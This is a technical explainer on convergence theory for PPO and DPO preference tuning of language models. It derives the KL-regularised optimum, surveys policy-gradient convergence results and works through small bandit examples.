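# Convergence guarantees for PPO and DPO in language model preference tuning

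## What do PPO and DPO do, and what would a guarantee say?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then adjust the model so that it produces the better kind more often. The two standard baselines are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes responses, a separate network scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the scoring network and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs with a classification loss.

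As late as February 2026, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) called the convergence of PPO "widely open" in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, before offering a theorem of their own. A common view nevertheless holds that PPO comes with convergence theory and DPO does not. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) makes a version of this claim about single steps, saying that PPO rests on the principle that every update should improve the model, whereas the intermediate steps of DPO training carry no such assurance. *BoostAPR* (2026), a paper on automated program repair, contains a convergence theorem for PPO and credits the method of proof to a "standard PPO convergence analysis" in the 2017 paper by Schulman and colleagues that introduced the algorithm. The 2017 paper tests PPO on simulated robots and Atari games but contains no convergence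 theorem.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah, 2025) takes a softer form of the view. It credits PPO with robust policy improvement, and lists among the open challenges that preference data collected beforehand often lack the diversity needed for good convergence. That concern is about data, whereas Wu and colleagues discuss single updates and *BoostAPR* discusses the point to which training converges. A guarantee about one of these implies nothing about the others, and the explanation depends on the objective that PPO and DPO share.

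### The shared objective

In this section, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, which gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y|x)$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning, usually already fine-tuned on example responses. A preference pair consists of a prompt, the response $y_w$ that a labeller preferred, and the response $y_l$ that lost.

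To learn anything from such pairs, both methods need an assumption that ties judgements to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which posits a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ for every response and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the reward gap:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a reward gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, and no number of comparisons can determine the reward's absolute level. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt.

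The Bradley–Terry assumption is strong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists the ways in which people violate it. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute decides each comparison, and different labellers have different tastes, which a single reward function averages away. The usual PPO pipeline and DPO both rely on Bradley–Terry, so this weakness does not favour either.

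With a reward in hand, the obvious goal would be to maximise it. In practice developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, partly because a learned reward is only trustworthy near the responses it came from, and partly to stop the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. This is the KL-regularised objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

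The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Each unit of divergence lowers the objective by $\beta > 0$.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

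Now define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Put this in place of $r(y)$ in the sum, and the reference policy cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

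The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy, and the objective value of any other policy is lower by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A large $\beta$ keeps $\pi^*$ close to the reference, while a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the response with the highest reward. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does $\pi^*$, whatever the reward.

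Training is still necessary even though the answer has a formula, because the formula includes $Z$, a sum over every possible response that nobody can compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

### Two routes to the same policy

The older route first fits a reward model, a separate network $r_\phi$ that maps a prompt and a response to a number. Developers typically start it from the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top, and fit it by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry:

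$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Then PPO adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise $J$, with $r_\phi$ standing in for the true reward. The two stages together are the classical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because text consists of discrete tokens, one cannot differentiate $J$ through sampling, so PPO estimates the gradient from responses that the policy writes during training. PPO treats every token as a separate action, but the score for the whole response arrives only at the last token. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected reward along the way so that the algorithm can spread credit over the earlier tokens. PPO also reuses each batch of responses for several updates and clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to discourage large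 steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that clipping does not make an update mathematically safe and that PPO can still fail with a poor critic or badly scaled rewards.

Wu and colleagues point out that PPO can learn different policies from two reward models that differ only by a constant. The two models encode the same preferences and have the same $\pi^*$, but the critic has to learn the level of the reward as well as the differences between rewards.

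DPO merges the two stages. Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged formula for the optimum, now with the prompt back in:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the intractable sum drops out, and the probability of a preference depends on nothing but $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, write down the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and the result is the DPO loss:

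$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\bigg[\log\sigma\bigg(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big]\bigg)\bigg].$$

With the logarithms grouped by response, this is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$. This weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors $y_l$ and close to 0 when it strongly favors $y_w$. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

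Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this trick does not restrict which rewards the method can express. Every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which can be found by shifting the reward for each prompt until $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ sums to one. This result covers what the formula can represent, not whether a trained implicit reward behaves like the scores of an ordinary reward model. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* listed the latter among the open questions in late 2023, when developers of open models were arguing over the two methods.

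The DPO loss does not contain the KL divergence. PPO applies the KL penalty to every response it samples, whereas in DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the constraint holds at the optimal solution but nothing enforces it before training reaches that solution. The formula supports this part of Wu and colleagues' complaint. DPO trains the policy as a classifier, so partway through training the loss can fall without $J$ rising.

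### A case small enough to solve by hand

Take one prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and $\beta = 0.5$.

Under Bradley–Terry, labellers prefer A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalizes. A gets $0.5\,e^{2} = 3.695$ and B gets $0.5$, so $Z = 4.195$ and $\pi^*$ gives A a probability of 0.881 and B 0.119. DPO reverses this calculation. The implicit reward of A is $0.5\log(0.881/0.5) = 0.283$ and that of B is $0.5\log(0.119/0.5) = -0.717$. These differ from the original rewards of 1 and 0, but the gap between them is still 1, so they give the same preference probability, 0.731.

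| Policy | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL from reference | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Copies the labellers | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.676 |
| Optimum $\pi^*$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| Always A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.653 |

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ chooses A more often than the labellers do. With a uniform reference, it raises the labellers' odds to the power $1/\beta$, which is 2 here, so odds of $e$ to one become $e^2$ to one. At $\beta = 1$ the policy would choose A exactly as often as the labellers do, and at $\beta = 2$ it would choose A only 62% of the time.

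### Three things a guarantee could cover

A guarantee for PPO or DPO may concern the optimiser, addressing whether training settles, where, and how fast. The theorem in *BoostAPR* is of this kind. It states that if the policy is smooth and rewards are bounded, the smallest expected squared gradient over $T$ updates is of order $1/\sqrt{T} + \sigma^2/B$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimate and $B$ is the batch size. Even at face value, this guarantees little. More updates do not shrink the second term, so the bound does not approach zero at a fixed batch size. Even a zero gradient would establish only that training had reached a stationary point, which need not be a good one.

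In the two-response case, training can appear to have converged when the policy is far from optimal. Let the single trainable parameter be the log-odds of A, and start from a policy that gives A a probability of 0.001. The gradient of $J$ there is only about 0.004, but $J$ is 1.06 below its best attainable value of 0.717. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that for non-convex objectives in general, an upper bound on the size of the gradient is a weaker notion of convergence than a rate for the reward itself. Most people take "guarantee" to mean global convergence, which is convergence to the best achievable value of the objective.

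DPO also has convergence theorems, although it is commonly said to have none. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves convergence bounds for gradient descent on the DPO loss when the policy is log-linear, meaning that it reweights the reference by the exponential of a linear function of fixed features. Under a mild condition on the data, the squared gradient is at least a constant multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum, so a small gradient implies a small error in this setting. For exact gradients, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) prove linear convergence, where the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, if the training pairs are sampled uniformly, and quadratic convergence, where each step roughly squares the error, if the sampler follows the current policy.

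An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows why the optimiser deserves separate attention. They tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward, and compared the reward that each method reached at a given KL from the reference. DPO did better than PPO even when PPO trained on the true reward. The two had the same objective, so the formula for $\pi^*$ cannot explain the difference, which must come from the optimisation or its settings. This was one small test from 2023, run by the inventors of DPO, and is too little evidence to rank the methods.

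An optimiser can also converge to the wrong policy. A guarantee about the target would establish that training aims at the best policy for the stated objective. The derivation above gives this guarantee for DPO if labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited and rich enough in comparisons, and the network can represent $\pi^*$. PPO's target maximises $J$ by construction, but this $J$ uses the learned reward $r_\phi$. A proof that PPO maximises the reward model's score would not show that the score matches what people want.

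A policy that is optimal for $J$ can still favour the response that people like less. Suppose the reference policy in the example instead starts with A at 0.05 and B at 0.95. The reward gap is still 1 and labellers still prefer A, but $\pi^*$ now gives A a probability of only 0.28. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy mostly writes B. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes the equivalence of the two methods depend on an assumption that rules this out, and adds a constraint to DPO so that the tuned policy favours the preferred response in every training pair. PPO with an exact reward would also move towards 0.28 in this example, so the problem comes from the objective and the reference policy.

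The remaining kind of guarantee concerns whether finitely many comparisons are enough to determine the target. Suppose we collect ten labels in the original example. If A wins seven times, the fitted reward gap is $\log(7/3) = 0.85$ and the tuned policy gives A probability 0.845, close to the correct 0.881. If A wins eight times, the probability is 0.941. If A wins all ten, which happens about 4% of the time, the best-fitting gap is infinite and the policy that minimises the loss always answers A, whatever $\beta$ is. The gap also grows without bound when a reward model is fitted to the same ten labels without further constraints.

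Rafailov and colleagues argue that because DPO amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model, it inherits that model's consistency, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, under suitable assumptions about how the pairs arise. There are also bounds for finite data. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses one in which the error in a response's estimated reward depends on how the comparisons in the dataset involve that response. The bound is loosest for responses that appear in no comparison. It also grows with the total number of possible prompt–response pairs, the same astronomical number that made $Z$ impossible to compute for real text, so although the bound is valid, it is far too loose to use for a language model. Coverage, the theorists' term for how well the data represent the responses that the target policy would write,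 also underlies the softer complaint about DPO's convergence.

The theory that Rafailov and colleagues gave for DPO covers its target and its data, but gives no convergence rate for gradient descent. *BoostAPR* claims a theorem for PPO that covers the optimiser and takes the reward as given. Much of the supposed contrast between a method with foundations and a method without them comes from comparing these answers to different questions. Both methods need answers about the target, the data and the optimiser. For PPO, the place to start is the older theory of policy gradients, because its guarantees derive from that theory.

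## When does policy gradient reach the best policy?

Policy gradient methods estimate how the expected reward changes with the policy's parameters, then adjust the parameters in the direction that increases it. PPO is one of these methods, but the strongest convergence theorems cover simpler related methods, mostly on small problems and with exact gradients.

Theorists state these results for a Markov decision process, in which the policy picks an action $a$ in each state $s$, earns a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the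 first action is $a$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average. The simplest case is a bandit, where the policy acts once in a single state. Each prompt becomes a bandit if we treat the whole response as a single action.

### What the gradient contains

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states and $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. The policy gradient theorem, due to Sutton and colleagues, is then

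$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu^{\pi_\theta}}\Big[\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\Big].$$

Changing $\theta$ also changes which states the policy visits, but the formula contains no derivative of $d_\mu^\pi$, which makes the gradient practical to estimate. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the sum is an average over actions the policy takes, so one can estimate it by running the policy and averaging $\nabla\log\pi$ times $Q$.

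Most of the theory assumes a tabular softmax policy, which has a free parameter $\theta(s,a)$, called a logit, for every state and action, and sets $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. Writing $\pi$ for $\pi_\theta$, the gradient's component for the logit $\theta(s,a)$ is then

$$\frac{d_\mu^{\pi}(s)\,\times\,\pi(a|s)\,\times\,A^{\pi}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The gradient is small if the policy rarely visits the state, if it rarely takes the action, or if the action is no better than average. Only the last is a sign that the policy is good. If the policy almost never takes an excellent action, the gradient barely raises that action's probability.

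### Why there is no easy guarantee

Gradient ascent on a concave function can't get stuck at a suboptimal point, because every stationary point is a global maximum. In a bandit, expected reward is linear in the action probabilities but not concave in the logits. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a three-armed bandit whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Logits of $(0, 0, 0)$ give each arm a probability of 1/3 and an expected reward of 0.6667. Logits of $(\ln 9, \ln 16, \ln 25)$ give probabilities of 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50 and an expected reward of 0.518. If expected reward were concave in the logits, its value at the midpoint of these two vectors would be at least the average of the two rewards, 0.5923. At the midpoint, $(\ln 3, \ln 4, \ln 5)$, it is only 0.5917.

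That violation is tiny, but a large one can occur with just two arms whose rewards are 1 and 0. The expected reward is then a logistic function of the difference between the logits, and this function is nearly flat where the expected reward is close to 0. The same flatness made the earlier two-response policy, which began with a probability of 0.001 on A, look as if it had converged.

A function can lack concavity and still have no bad stationary points. The property that theorists use to show this is gradient domination, which holds when the gap to the best value is at most a constant times the size of the gradient. The gradient can then vanish only at the top. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a version for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Their proof starts from the performance difference lemma,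 which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

$$V^{\pi'}(\mu) - V^{\pi}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu^{\pi'}}\Big[\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big].$$

The gap in expected return between a new policy and an old one is the expected sum of the old policy's advantages over the states and actions the new policy visits. If the old policy is worse than the best policy, some action must therefore have a positive advantage in some state that the best policy visits, and moving probability towards that action increases the expected return. However, the gradient weights each state by how often the *old* policy visits it, while the gap depends on how often the *best* policy does. The constant in the bound therefore contains the largest ratio, over states, of the best policy's visit frequency to the old policy's.

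With softmax parameters the property gets weaker. For a bandit with a single best action $a^*$, Mei and colleagues prove that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\big\| \;\ge\; \pi_\theta(a^*)\,\big(r(a^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\big).$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is the gradient's component for $a^*$, and a vector is at least as long as any of its components. The factor $\pi_\theta(a^*)$ makes the bound weak when the policy rarely picks the best arm, and no other proof can remove it. For example, when the rewards are 5, 4 and 4, a policy might give the best arm a probability of 0.002 and split the rest almost equally between the other two. Its expected reward is then 0.998 below the best, but the length of its gradient is only about 0.0024.

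### How fast the methods converge

Agarwal and colleagues first proved that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy converges to the best policy, provided that the gradients are exact, the step size is small and every state has some chance of being the starting state. They gave no convergence rate but conjectured that the method can be exponentially slow. Mei and colleagues found a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ steps, with a constant that depends on the problem and the starting policy. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, confirmed the conjecture by constructing a problem on which that constant is so large that convergence takes exponential time. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, proved a much faster rate for a modified method and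 objective.

| Method | Steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the best value | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Order $1/\epsilon$, times a constant that can be enormous | Mei and colleagues |
| Policy gradient, worst case | At least $\frac{c_1}{\eta}\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^{2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$ for an average gap of 0.07 | Li and colleagues |
| Natural policy gradient | $\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon}$ | Agarwal and colleagues |
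| Policy gradient, entropy bonus | Order $\log(1/\epsilon)$, times a constant that depends on the rarest action | Mei and colleagues |
| Natural policy gradient, entropy bonus $\tau$ | Order $\frac{1}{\eta\tau}\log(1/\epsilon)$ | Cen and colleagues |

All five results assume tabular softmax policies and exact gradients. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. The last two rows give the gap in the objective that includes the bonus.

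For a bandit with $K$ arms and a uniform starting policy, Mei and colleagues bound the gap by $5K^2/t$. This bound is fine for ten arms, but if the arms are the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the numerator is $5\times 10^{940}$. The dependence on the starting policy also appears in experiments. On a bandit with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, they ran exact gradient ascent from two similar policies. When the best arm started with probability 0.05 and the second-best with 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best arm and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

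Li and colleagues' problem repeats this detour along a chain of states. Every state offers at most three actions, and the starting policy is uniform. The best action in a state pays off only once the policy behaves well in the states before it. Until then the action yields less than the alternatives, so exact gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability. By the time the action becomes the better choice, its probability is tiny, and the policy needs even longer to recover. The time to learn a state is at least about the 1.5th power of the time to learn the state two places earlier, so ten such steps raise the initial time to roughly the 58th power. Li and colleagues designed the problem to be slow and leave the constants unspecified, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular training run will be slow. It does rule out a general guarantee that softmax policy gradient finishes in reasonable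 time.

Natural policy gradient avoids the detour by measuring steps differently. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how much the policy's distribution changes when each parameter changes. For a tabular softmax policy, this cancels both $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ and $\pi(a|s)$, and only the advantage remains:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\Big).$$

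Under natural policy gradient, rare actions grow at a rate that depends on how good they are. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for this method contains neither the number of states nor the number of actions. If a bandit's best arm starts with a probability of one in a million, Mei and colleagues' upper bound on the gap under ordinary policy gradient is at least $5\times10^{12}/t$, because it contains the inverse square of that probability. The bound for natural policy gradient depends only on the logarithm of that probability, and with $\eta=1$ it is about $15/t$. Li and colleagues point out that comparing two upper bounds proves little by itself, but their lower bound shows that the difference between the methods is real.

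Li and colleagues say that this helps explain why methods based on natural gradients, "such as PPO", work better in practice. This is a stretch, because PPO does not compute a natural gradient. Döring and colleagues note that the first step PPO takes on each fresh batch follows the ordinary policy gradient. With exact gradients and one step per batch, PPO on a tabular softmax policy is therefore softmax policy gradient, so the exponential lower bound applies to it.

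### Where training starts

These theorems involve two starting points, the starting policy and the distribution $\mu$ of starting states. The 7,000-step detour shows the effect of the starting policy. The convergence theorems for ordinary policy gradient require $\mu$ to give every state a positive probability.

Mei and colleagues give an example in which gradient ascent fails to reach the best policy without this condition. The example has several separate bandits, one per state, and gradient ascent never starts in one of them. The gradient for that state is zero, so the policy there never improves. A collection of prompts has the same structure, so a tabular policy would learn nothing about a prompt that is absent from training. A neural network shares its weights across prompts, so training does change its behaviour on unseen ones, but the theorem does not guarantee that the change is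 an improvement.

Policy gradient can stall far from the best policy if the current policy can reach every state but reaches some too rarely. Agarwal and colleagues study a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. The policy starts at the near end and, in every state, takes the forward action with probability below 1/4. With about 1,000 states, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-119}$, although the policy's value is at least 125 below the best. The second derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions also fail. These results hold even when the gradient is computed exactly. A gradient estimated from samples would be zero, because the policy would never reach the reward.

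Agarwal and colleagues suggest training from a broader set of starting states than the ones of interest, which works when one can start the policy in any state, but a language model starts at the prompt. If tokens are the actions, the condition fails because partial responses are also states and $\mu$ gives them no weight. The condition holds if the whole response is the action and every prompt appears in training, but the number of actions is then enormous.

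### The case closest to preference tuning

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions, which changes the optimum. In ordinary reinforcement learning this bias is unwanted, and Mei and colleagues discuss ways to remove it. Preference tuning does not have this problem, because the KL penalty is part of the objective developers want to maximise.

Take one prompt and treat each response $y$ as an arm. The natural-gradient step is short enough to derive in full. Define the penalised reward under the current policy as

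$$f_t(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

so that $J(\pi_t)$ is the average of $f_t$. The ordinary gradient for the logit of $y$ is $\pi_t(y)\,[f_t(y) - J(\pi_t)]$. The natural gradient drops the factor $\pi_t(y)$, and normalisation cancels anything that is the same for every response, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta f_t(y)} \;=\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\;e^{\eta r(y)}.$$

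The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the last two factors are proportional to $\pi^*(y)^{\eta\beta}$. Take logarithms and subtract $\log\pi^*(y)$ from both sides:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi^*(y)} = (1-\eta\beta)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi^*(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every response, so each step multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two responses by exactly $1-\eta\beta$, for any step size up to $1/\beta$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.9, and 44 steps leave just under 1% of the error. With $\eta = 1/\beta$, a single step reaches the optimum. Cen and colleagues prove a linear rate for the same kind of update with many states.

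If training starts at the reference policy, the policies along the way have a simple form too:

$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^t}{\beta}\,r(y)\Big).$$

Each policy reached before convergence is optimal for a larger KL penalty than the intended one, so stopping early in this idealised setting amounts to choosing a larger $\beta$.

In the earlier two-response example, with rewards of 1 and 0, $\beta = 0.5$ and a uniform reference, natural-gradient steps of size 1 raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.731, 0.818 and 0.852, approaching 0.881. Natural gradients are much faster than ordinary gradients when A starts at 0.001. The first natural-gradient step of size 1 raises A's log-odds by 4.5, and A's probability passes 50% on the third step. The first ordinary gradient step of the same size, taken on the log-odds directly, raises them by only 0.004,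 and A needs more than 250 steps to reach 50%.

Entropy or KL regularisation doesn't help the ordinary gradient as much. For a bandit with an entropy bonus, Mei and colleagues prove a linear rate in which the error bound is multiplied by $1-\eta\tau\min_a\pi_t(a)$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the weight on the entropy bonus. The probability of the least likely response therefore limits the guaranteed progress per step, and with $10^{470}$ possible responses that probability is at most $10^{-470}$.

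For text, though, computing the exact natural-gradient step is as impractical as computing $\pi^*$ from its formula, because both require the reward of every possible response.

### The improvement bound behind PPO

Wu and colleagues' claim that every PPO update should improve the model goes back to a different line of theory, which concerns single steps. It also starts from the performance difference lemma. The lemma gives the exact gain from switching to a new policy $\pi'$, but it requires the states that $\pi'$ would visit, and before the switch there are only data from the old policy $\pi$. The natural fix is to use the old states:

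$$L_\pi(\pi') = V^\pi(\mu) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

This surrogate is wrong only to the extent that the two policies visit different states. Suppose that in every state they differ by at most $\alpha$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Then the absolute differences between their visiting frequencies add up to at most $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. The expected advantage in any state is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, because this expectation is zero under $\pi$ itself. Multiplying these two bounds, along with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives

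$$V^{\pi'}(\mu) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

The possible gain in $L_\pi$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the penalty grows with $\alpha^2$. So if any change improves the surrogate, a small enough version of it improves the true value. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every step therefore never makes the policy worse.

Kakade and Langford used this reasoning for conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of a new policy into the old one. Agarwal and colleagues observe that the resulting policy grows with every iteration because it has to store all the policies in the mixture. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO; Schulman and colleagues, 2015) extends the bound to arbitrary new policies and expresses the distance between policies as a KL divergence. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and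 colleagues, 2023) describes TRPO as an answer to the difficulty of choosing a step size for policy gradients.

The bound guarantees improvement only for very small steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, the penalty is about $39{,}600\,\alpha^2$ and the surrogate can gain at most $200\,\alpha$, so the bound guarantees no improvement once the policy changes by more than half a percentage point in some state. In practice, TRPO drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on the *average* KL divergence over sampled states. The user picks this limit, and the bound no longer guarantees that the step improves the policy. Solving the constrained problem requires second-order information, which takes a lot of computation for large networks, so PPO replaced the constraint with clipping so that ordinary gradient steps would be enough. Döring and colleagues call the connection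 between PPO and TRPO "rather heuristic" and ignore it in their proof.

Even the exact bound would not establish global convergence, because a policy can improve at every step and still stall below the best value. In the bandit setting, where each whole response is a single action, $\gamma = 0$ and the penalty vanishes because the choice of response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The surrogate is then exact at any distance between the policies, and the reason to keep steps small is that estimates from old samples become noisy as the policies move apart.

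### Samples and neural networks

When gradients are estimated from samples, every step is affected by errors in the advantages. Cen and colleagues show that natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus still converges at its linear rate until its distance from the optimum reaches a floor proportional to the largest error in any estimate. The KL bandit has the same floor. If the reward estimates are off by up to 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the final log-odds between two responses can be wrong by up to 2, so the odds can be wrong by a factor of about 7. A smaller $\beta$ makes the possible error larger.

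Restricting the policy weakens the guarantee more. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a variant of natural policy gradient for log-linear policies and bound the gap of the best policy found in $T$ steps by a sum of three terms. The optimisation term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, more slowly than in the tabular case. The estimation term shrinks with more samples. The third term comes from the error of the best linear fit to the action values, measured on the states that a good policy would visit, and neither more steps nor more samples reduce it. The bound multiplies the square root of this error by $\sqrt{4|\mathcal A|}/(1-\gamma)$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the numerator alone is about 447. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) recovers a linear rate for such policies under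 further conditions on the features and on coverage, again only up to an approximation error.

A small example shows how a restricted policy gets stuck. Three responses have features −1, 0 and 1 and rewards 0.8, 0 and 1, and the policy is proportional to $e^{\theta\phi(y)}$, where $\phi(y)$ is the feature and $\theta$ is a single trainable number. A large positive $\theta$ puts nearly all the probability on the best response. But at $\theta=-1$ the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the gradient points towards more negative values, so exact gradient ascent from there approaches a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. Natural policy gradient moves in the same direction, because with one parameter it changes only the step length. A tabular softmax policy with the same starting probabilities would reach 1, because it could raise the third response's probability without first shifting probability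 to the second, which has zero reward.

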